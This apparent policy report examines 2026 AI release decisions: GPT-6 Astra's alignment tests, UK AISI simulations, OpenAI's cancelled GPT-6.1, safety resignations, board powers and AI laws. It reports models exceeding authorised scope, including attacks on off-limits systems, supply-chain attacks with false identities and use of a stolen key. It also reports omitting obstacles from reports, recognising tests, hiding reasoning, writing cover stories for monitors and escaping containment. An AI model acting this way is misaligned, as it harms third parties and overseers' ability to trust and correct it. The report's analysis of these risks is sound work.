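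The delay also carried a commercial risk because Astra was OpenAI's flagship. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that when the release began, OpenAI claimed the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. While OpenAI waited, customers had to use one of its older models or a rival's. Anthropic, meanwhile, had decided that it did not need a similar pause. OpenAI's delay is evidence that a company in a race will sometimes give up time for safety, though it gave up only weeks.

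### OpenAI's alignment results at release

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", a phrase quoted by the news site Transformer. The evidence was mostly a comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are some of the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks off-limits systems when a hacking problem is too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
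| Tries to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 tasks | 34 tasks |

OpenAI built the first test in response to the Hugging Face breach. Engineers took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the systems around the exercise, where the model was not supposed to look. Stealing this flag took real effort but was much easier than solving the assigned problem. Sol attacked those systems in about 56% of runs, a rounded figure that OpenAI gave two days before the launch. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

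OpenAI ran this test without its usual hacking safeguards to measure the model's own tendencies. It said it had not trained Astra on copies of the test or of the breach, but had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It created the tests of refusals and warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned those particular tests. These results suggest that the training had some general effect.

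The simulated coding tasks, which OpenAI based on its own staff's past work, are the closest of these tests to ordinary use. Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour fell by about half, to 0.063%, or about 630 cases in a million tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission. OpenAI traced most such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

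### Reasons to doubt those results

Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned its suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that the suspicions the models wrote down don't fully explain the improvement, but the check can't rule out an effect from suspicions they didn't write down.

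A harsher post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that a model could pass many of the published tests without being well aligned, and that nobody can rule out that Astra was only pretending to be aligned.

Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Because the test was so short and Astra showed this awareness so often, Apollo concluded that the results provided no substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

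OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but it released the model because its alignment tests had gone well. The decision therefore depended more on those tests, which Astra's suspicions had made less reliable.

On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a model's not failing a test does not prove that it will behave reliably elsewhere.

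### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based its test on real incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in late July, AI agents the institute was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools, but had authorised them to attack only a practice network. OpenAI later wrote that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models.

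AISI tested Astra in an entirely simulated environment, with other AI models standing in for the computers, websites and people it dealt with, so its attacks could not reach anyone. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI also turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks.

When the rules of the exercise did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It attempted supply-chain attacks, trying to slip malicious code into open-source software that other programs depend on. Sometimes it invented false identities or first made honest contributions to win the developers' trust. When the rules explicitly put the internet off limits, it went beyond its target in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

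In a subset of runs, Astra always considered what the exercise allowed. It often asked the user before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automatic replies. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the replies were automatic.

AISI published a fuller report on 28 September. Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*), more than four times the 6.3% rate for Sol, the model it was supposed to improve on.

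### Why the figures differ

The rise from 12% to 29.2% probably does not mean Astra's behaviour got worse in September. The 12% comes from one version of the rules. For the later report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), staff read the runs afterwards and recorded which stages of an attack each one reached. The first two stages had no effects outside the exercise, but creating a false identity and all later stages did. The resulting rate depends on how far an attack must go to count and on which runs are included.

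OpenAI's result of zero is harder to reconcile with AISI's, since both tests involved difficult hacking problems and had the usual protections switched off. The most likely explanation is that the tests offered different temptations. OpenAI had planted the forbidden flag in the systems surrounding the exercise, so taking it was plainly cheating, which Astra's training had penalised. AISI's exercise left a route to the internet open, and the version that produced the 12% had no rule about using it. A model that treats whatever is not forbidden as permitted could pass OpenAI's test and fail AISI's. The drop to 0.4% under an explicit ban fits this explanation, as does the secret key that Astra took in OpenAI's own simulation.

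Part of the gap between Astra and Sol may also reflect capability. Building a false identity and winning a developer's trust takes many steps, and a weaker model might give up or fail before its attack counted. Sol's 56% on OpenAI's test shows that it was willing to break the rules. Even if Astra was only more capable and not more willing, it would still be more dangerous.

The realism objection applies here too. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence about real behaviour. AISI acknowledged this and began further experiments. It also noted that models from another developer had wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems, so a model's belief that it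 is in a simulation does little to protect real people from its attacks.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that the institute tested the model before its public release. OpenAI reported the results, 60 in 499 and 2 in 500, in its system card, so it knew about the problem when it launched the model. It is less clear whether OpenAI knew that Sol did better on the same test, because AISI published that comparison 25 days later.

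OpenAI did not hide the result, but it did not draw attention to it either. Its launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), lists seven things as the most important to know about Astra's safety. They include that Astra was better aligned than Sol, but not AISI's finding. Gooding, writing for a software security company in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, found something "unintentionally comical" in the announcement's comparison of the two models.

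OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing the model. AISI had tested it with filters turned off, and customers would use it with them on. OpenAI had extended its internal monitoring to customers' work with tools, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions. Few customers would give the model an exercise like AISI's, and adding one sentence to the instructions removed nearly all of the behaviour.

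The remaining risk depends on how well those safeguards work. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers ran 10,000 such exercises a month and the safeguards stopped 99% of the attacks. At AISI's rate of 12%, the model would attempt 1,200 attacks a month, and 12 would succeed. If the safeguards stopped only 90%, 120 would succeed. If every customer forbade internet use, the model would attempt about 40 attacks, and usually none would succeed if the safeguards stopped 99%.

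OpenAI therefore took AISI's result into account but still launched the model. It relied on filters and monitors to contain a tendency that its training had not removed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Executives could also counter AISI's result in good faith by citing several better ones from OpenAI's own tests.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled the launch on 28 September because the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope and reporting honestly on its work. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that a model stays within scope if it does only what the user has authorised, and reports honestly if it tells the user what it did and what it could not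 complete.

Neither fault crosses a threshold in OpenAI's frameworks, but after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the company had promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch. The cancellation is the clearest public case of a developer acting on a bad alignment result when it had a product ready to sell.

But OpenAI published no figures. Outsiders don't know whether the model overstepped its authority slightly more often than GPT-6 Astra or ten times as often, or how many runs the comparison used. Baronchelli welcomed the decision but noted that the information released could not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision "great news", but wanted independent oversight so that such choices would not depend entirely on a company's voluntary process.

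AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra came out on the day of the cancellation, and it also described a model that exceeded its authorised scope. No public evidence shows that the report influenced OpenAI, but after its publication, launching a model that was worse in this respect would have been much harder to defend.

The decisions on GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 fit a rule that a new model must not behave worse than the last one on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did better than Sol on most of them, and cancelled GPT-6.1, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two. If OpenAI had applied the same rule to AISI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Sol, it would have had to hold back GPT-6 Astra as well. OpenAI's decisions may therefore have depended as much on who ran the tests as on the results.

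### What made the cancellation affordable

OpenAI already had a very strong model on sale, GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than four weeks. Customers never got GPT-6.1 but could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI lost only the extra sales that a somewhat better model would have brought.

A replacement was also close. OpenAI published the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post written around the time of the September launch, mentioned that GPT-6.1 already existed and estimated that most of its training took about a week. If that is right, OpenAI threw away much less work than it would have by abandoning an entirely new model.

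Public attention made a launch riskier. After the Hugging Face breach, the resignations of safety researchers and AISI's findings, journalists were ready to look for faults in the next release. If GPT-6.1 had then attacked a real company, OpenAI could not have claimed to be surprised.

Some invented figures show how much a good predecessor matters. Suppose GPT-6 Astra earns $100 million a week and GPT-6.1 would raise that by 5%. Going without GPT-6.1 for six weeks then costs $30 million. If a serious failure would cost the company $500 million, cancelling is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 6%. If the company instead has no comparable model on sale and waiting costs it half its revenue, the six weeks cost $300 million, and cancelling is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is above 60%. In the first worked example, a bad result from the noisy test put the chance of a fault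 at 23%, so a company would act on that result only if it had a good predecessor on sale.

The decision still hurt OpenAI, which had to write off the work that went into the model, disappoint customers who were expecting it, and compete that autumn with one fewer new model. It also admitted publicly, while preparing to sell shares, that a newer model was less honest than an older one.

GPT-6.1 may have been barely better than GPT-6, and OpenAI may have turned a minor product decision into good publicity. Without figures comparing the two models, nobody can rule this out. But if OpenAI had only wanted to skip a version, it could have done so quietly, without telling investors and customers that its training had made a model worse.

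### How GPT-6.2 Astra did

OpenAI had already given up one launch when it faced a similar result with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better performance on demanding tasks with fewer tokens, so the model had clear commercial value. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that reached the High level for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework.

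*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main findings of the system card. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work. It was more likely to omit obstacles it knew about from reports on its work, and it showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called Blocker Deception, whose name suggests that it measures these omissions.

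On the two measures that had led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1, the new model was therefore roughly level with GPT-6 Astra in its work as an agent and worse in at least one aspect of honest reporting. OpenAI still released it, so the company did not treat every decline in honesty as a reason to cancel a model.

Mowshowitz thought even the unchanged scores were bad news. He expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, while the models take on harder and riskier work. On that view, a model that scores the same as its predecessor is probably less safe in use.

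The regression in GPT-6.2 may have been much smaller than the one in GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have cancelled GPT-6.1 mainly because the model exceeded its authority. Either would be a good reason to treat the two models differently. Commercial pressure could also explain the difference, because a second cancellation would have left OpenAI selling its September model into the winter. Outsiders would need the GPT-6.1 results to tell these explanations apart, and only OpenAI can publish them.

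## Staff and boards who try to stop a release

OpenAI's safety frameworks did not oblige it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision was up to its executives. Others inside an AI company can advise, overrule or replace its executives. But as far as the public knows, no committee, board or trust at OpenAI or Anthropic has ever blocked a release. In autumn 2026, employees of both companies voiced their doubts publicly.

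### Formal powers at OpenAI and Anthropic

| Body | Who chooses it | What it sees | What it can do about a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | Recommend |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | It is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Any reports it requests from executives | Review the decision and delay the release |
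| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, which employs the officer | Risk reports | Judge, with the chief executive, whether a report is adequate |
| Anthropic's board | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share decides the other seats | Risk reports | Overrule or replace the executives |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Risk reports that need its approval, and advance notice of some major decisions | Elect and remove a majority of the directors |

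OpenAI's advisory group has the least independence of the five. Its members serve one-year terms, and the chief executive who appoints them can launch a model without waiting for their advice. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting in August 2026, that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so a member could not gain time by withholding a recommendation. The group also tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

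The group considers alignment results only as part of its work on severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High level in one of these areas, OpenAI has to show that the model could not cause severe harm by itself. Evidence that the model rarely deceives or schemes can show this, but OpenAI can also rely on monitors that would catch the model or permissions that would restrict it. If a model does badly on a deception test, executives can therefore improve the monitor instead of changing the model.

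The board committee has more power. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight body with Zico Kolter as chair, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Five months later, before a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The Preparedness Framework describes a less direct power, in which the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. Under both descriptions, the committee depends on executives for most of its information.

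OpenAI also reorganised the staff who produce that information. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The merger matters either way, because one manager now oversees both the people who build models and the people who might ask for a delay.

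Under the framework, ordinary employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, unless the material is highly sensitive. This lets them find out if executives overrule the group.

### What Anthropic's trust can and cannot do

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares a decision with the chief executive, which formally lets the officer refuse. But the officer works for the company that the chief executive runs. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be more independent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that keep the trust's five trustees from having any financial interest in the company.

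The trust cannot block a model's release directly. It owns a single special share, which generally carries only the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to persuade those directors to order a delay, or replace them with people who would. That could take longer than the few days that often separate the last test results from a release.

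The trustees might not hear of the problem in time either. Anthropic has to warn them before certain major actions. The blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, but does not mention an ordinary product launch.

Vacancies have weakened the trust further. According to loops, the board had seven seats in early October 2026, and the trust was entitled to fill four. One of the four had been empty since May, so the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided any launch on which the board split three to three. There is no sign that the board ever split this way, but the trust did not use all its power when it left a seat empty for months.

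The trust also had a vacancy at the end of that month. Its four members were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). None of them is best known for work on alignment. They can ask whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but they would probably need help to judge whether a 30% rate of harmful actions in a simulation should stop a release. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

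He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic's seven founders, together with its employees, could overrule the trust. The founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders to force or stop a launch.

Anthropic's directors have some legal room for caution because the company is a public benefit corporation, so they must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' profits. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) contrasts this with Twitter, whose directors might have breached their duty to shareholders if they had rejected Elon Musk's very high offer because they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could more easily defend rejecting such an offer. They could defend an expensive delay in the same way, but they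 have wide legal discretion over what counts as a benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

### The resignations of 2026

Safety staff had been leaving AI companies all year. In February, an Anthropic researcher and an OpenAI researcher left within days of each other, the latter citing ethical concerns, and OpenAI dismantled a team whose job was to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

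Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He believed Anthropic's staff had grasped them but were racing anyway because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

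Two of his colleagues publicly supported him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

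These statements show that some of the people closest to the tests distrust the models' alignment, but they give little evidence of whether executives had ignored a particular result. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* took the researchers seriously but called such vague warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". It also reported that critics suspect the companies of exaggerating how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and resigning is an unlikely way to promote a company.

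On 3 October, five days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from the company. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported his complaint that the company rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care.

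Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than its rules. The company releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

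His argument is persuasive for failures that nobody can undo, but weaker for failures like the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. OpenAI could withdraw that update within days, and learned from it to test for sycophancy.

### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

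Employees were debating several responses:

- Keep working on the problem, which some insiders think they can solve.
- Stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the company.
- Keep the models inside but sell products built with them, for instance in science or mathematics.
- Stop training new models altogether.

Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

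OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". As an example, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. In their quoted replies, neither company denied that its staff had these doubts.

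Two dozen people are a small share of the staff at these companies, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what most employees think. It also gives no test scores, so readers can't tell whether the internal models are less aligned than the public ones or only more dangerous when they misbehave. Its central claim is still plausible, since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face breach.

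Executives and staff disagree more about who should slow down than about the danger. Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for industry-wide limits on AI development. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also describes slowing down in its share filing as something the industry must do together. A promise that depends on what rivals do is little help to an employee who wants the company to hold back a model this month.

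### How staff can influence a launch without formal power

Employees can threaten to resign over a launch. In the first worked example, the company launched despite a bad result from the noisy test, because launching had an expected loss of $114 million and a delay cost $200 million. If launching would also make essential researchers resign, and replacing them would cost more than $86 million, the company would do better to delay. With a close rival, a delay costs $400 million, so the resignations would have to cost more than $286 million to change the decision.

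Employees can also defeat a board by threatening to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days after nearly all employees threatened to quit. Although the dispute was not about a test result, directors who consider stopping a launch now have reason to ask whether the staff would support them or the chief executive.

Publicity works faster than resignation alone. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks later, though the timing does not prove a connection.

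Refusing to sign off may be stronger, because it can stop a launch before it causes harm. It works only if the launch needs the signature, as a submarine's certification does under SUBSAFE. OpenAI's chief executive doesn't need the advisory group's approval, and if an employee refuses to write a safety report, a manager can give the job to someone else.

An employee with valuable shares has a reason not to say anything that might lower their price, especially just before the company goes public. An employee who has already sold enough shares can afford to speak, but then critics question the motive. After Robinson resigned, some people online demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company over conscience disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. This would help readers judge a leaver's incentives, but not whether the warning was correct.

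Confidentiality keeps the most useful evidence inside the company. The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets. But he argued that outsiders could not judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what kind of information was involved. Whatever the three did, colleagues who see a bad result may now hesitate more to share it, and a warning is easy to dismiss as vague if it doesn't include the result.

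The belief that a less careful rival would gain may be what most discourages staff and boards from trying to stop a release, because it affects the people who take the danger seriously. Anthropic used this argument against pausing on its own, and an employee can use it against resigning, since someone less worried might take the job.

### Why an internal model is still dangerous

Keeping a model inside a company prevents some harm, because criminals can't ask it for help with a weapon and the company can switch it off without upsetting customers. It protects much less against a model that misbehaves on its own. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

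Companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards than public ones. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said such models had not necessarily had much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing during the Hugging Face breach. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

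Some invented figures show how much the safeguards matter. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks:

| Where the model runs | Tasks per week | Harmful attempts | Attempts that safeguards stop | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale, with safeguards | 100 million | 10,000 | 99% | 100 |
| Internal only, without safeguards | 2 million | 200 | None | 200 |
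| Internal only, with safeguards | 2 million | 200 | 99% | 2 |

Withdrawing this model from sale would double the harm if the company ran it internally without safeguards. An internal success could also be worse than a public one, because the model may have access to the company's code, its security systems and the training of later models. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if that fails. A company with that plan would use its strongest internal model on its most sensitive projects.

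A company in a race might prefer using a new model internally to halting training. It gives up sales but keeps the model's help with research, so rivals gain less ground. Outsiders lose the most, since they can't test a model that isn't for sale.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the danger. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and has accepted that isolated computing environments alone cannot contain its most capable models. Four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, are starting to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for discussions with employees, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Worried employees could talk to these assessors,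 who do not depend on OpenAI for a salary but still depend on it for access.

### Which changes of culture have evidence behind them

Robinson wants AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. The best evidence for a similar approach comes from SUBSAFE, although that programme relies on rules and divided authority as much as on culture. NASA's experience suggests that encouraging people to speak up achieves little if the managers who hear them are also responsible for the schedule.

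Within AI, the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is some evidence for taking experts' unease seriously even when they can't quantify it. But it is only one case, and nobody has published a count of how often testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

There is less evidence for other proposals, such as channels for raising concerns, staff access to test summaries and outside assessors on the premises. They all sound sensible, but no published study appears to have compared AI companies' decisions with and without them. OpenAI could easily supply some of the missing data. Its framework already requires it to document the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so it could publish how often the group advised against a launch and how often executives went ahead anyway.

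## Laws and agreements that could make a result binding

Employees and directors who want to delay a release have to persuade the executives or replace them. A law could require the delay, and an agreement among developers could reduce how far a developer falls behind its competitors by delaying. The laws passed so far mostly require developers to write down how they will handle dangerous models. A developer's own promises often determine whether it must withhold a model after a bad test result.

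### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how the company reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

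SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but it does not set the thresholds or require a delay when a model crosses one. A company must therefore delay a launch if its framework promises to, but can go ahead if the framework promises only that executives will weigh the evidence and they have done so. OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels has legal force in California, but only while OpenAI keeps it in its framework.

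The law also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. By release day, the company has to publish a summary of its assessments of that risk and their results. The summary should include evidence that a model might escape human control, but usually not evidence that it flatters users, so a law like this would have had little bearing on the GPT-4o update.

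Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Deception by a model counts only if the model was trying to get round its developer's controls, materially raised catastrophic risk, and did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, so a bad result on an alignment test is not reportable. The other grounds for reporting all involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would probably have qualified only if the models had deceived OpenAI in this way.

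The whistleblower rules may offer more help to a tester who finds a bad result. A developer cannot use a contract to stop safety staff from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows in court that such a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These rules do not protect someone who takes the result to a journalist.

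### A rule the company can rewrite

Under SB 53, a company whose model crosses a threshold at which its framework says to wait can obey, break the rule and risk a fine, or change the framework. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could launch the model before explaining the change. The law does not prevent a company from withdrawing a promise to pause, and it was already in force when Anthropic did so.

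SB 53 may encourage vague frameworks, because a company that promises more exposes itself to more lawsuits. If one developer promises to stop at a certain test score and another promises to consider all relevant evidence, the Attorney General can easily check only the first promise. Publishing the frameworks still has some value, because critics can compare versions and ask why a developer removed a rule.

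A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much depends on the wording. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, describes the model as the company's most capable for coding tasks that involve tools and many steps. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high hacking risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said the model had crossed the hacking threshold but OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before launch.

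OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model both posed a high hacking risk and could work autonomously for long periods. It said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model, the same report that described OpenAI's compliance with the rule.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Its text contains no similar excuse for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide which reading was correct. Only the Attorney General can bring the case, so the Midas Project cannot get a ruling by itself.

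### New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to requiring developers to act on test results. In June 2025, its legislature passed a bill that would have barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed this ban and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

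What remains of New York's act closely follows SB 53, including the requirement that companies obey a framework they write and can change. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, but has no whistleblower protections. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as who owns the company and whom officials should contact. A release could therefore be illegal because the developer hadn't filed the statement, but not because of a bad test result.

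The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive reports and administer the rules. The department can write further regulations, so New York could later require more detailed reporting without passing another law.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making a bad test result binding. Since 2 August 2025, it has placed duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the EU treats as posing "systemic" risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate their models, reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the default way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

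A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to set criteria for acceptable risk before deciding whether to go ahead. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces this commitment, which covers developing and using a model as well as selling it. The steps are:

1. Define which levels of risk are acceptable.
2. Test the model and determine whether its risks meet those criteria.
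3. Go ahead only if they do. Otherwise, hold, restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and assess it again.

Alignment results are relevant to this process because an appendix to the Code lists misalignment with human intent as a possible source of systemic risk. The European Commission also says companies must consider how autonomously a model can act and how people use it as an agent.

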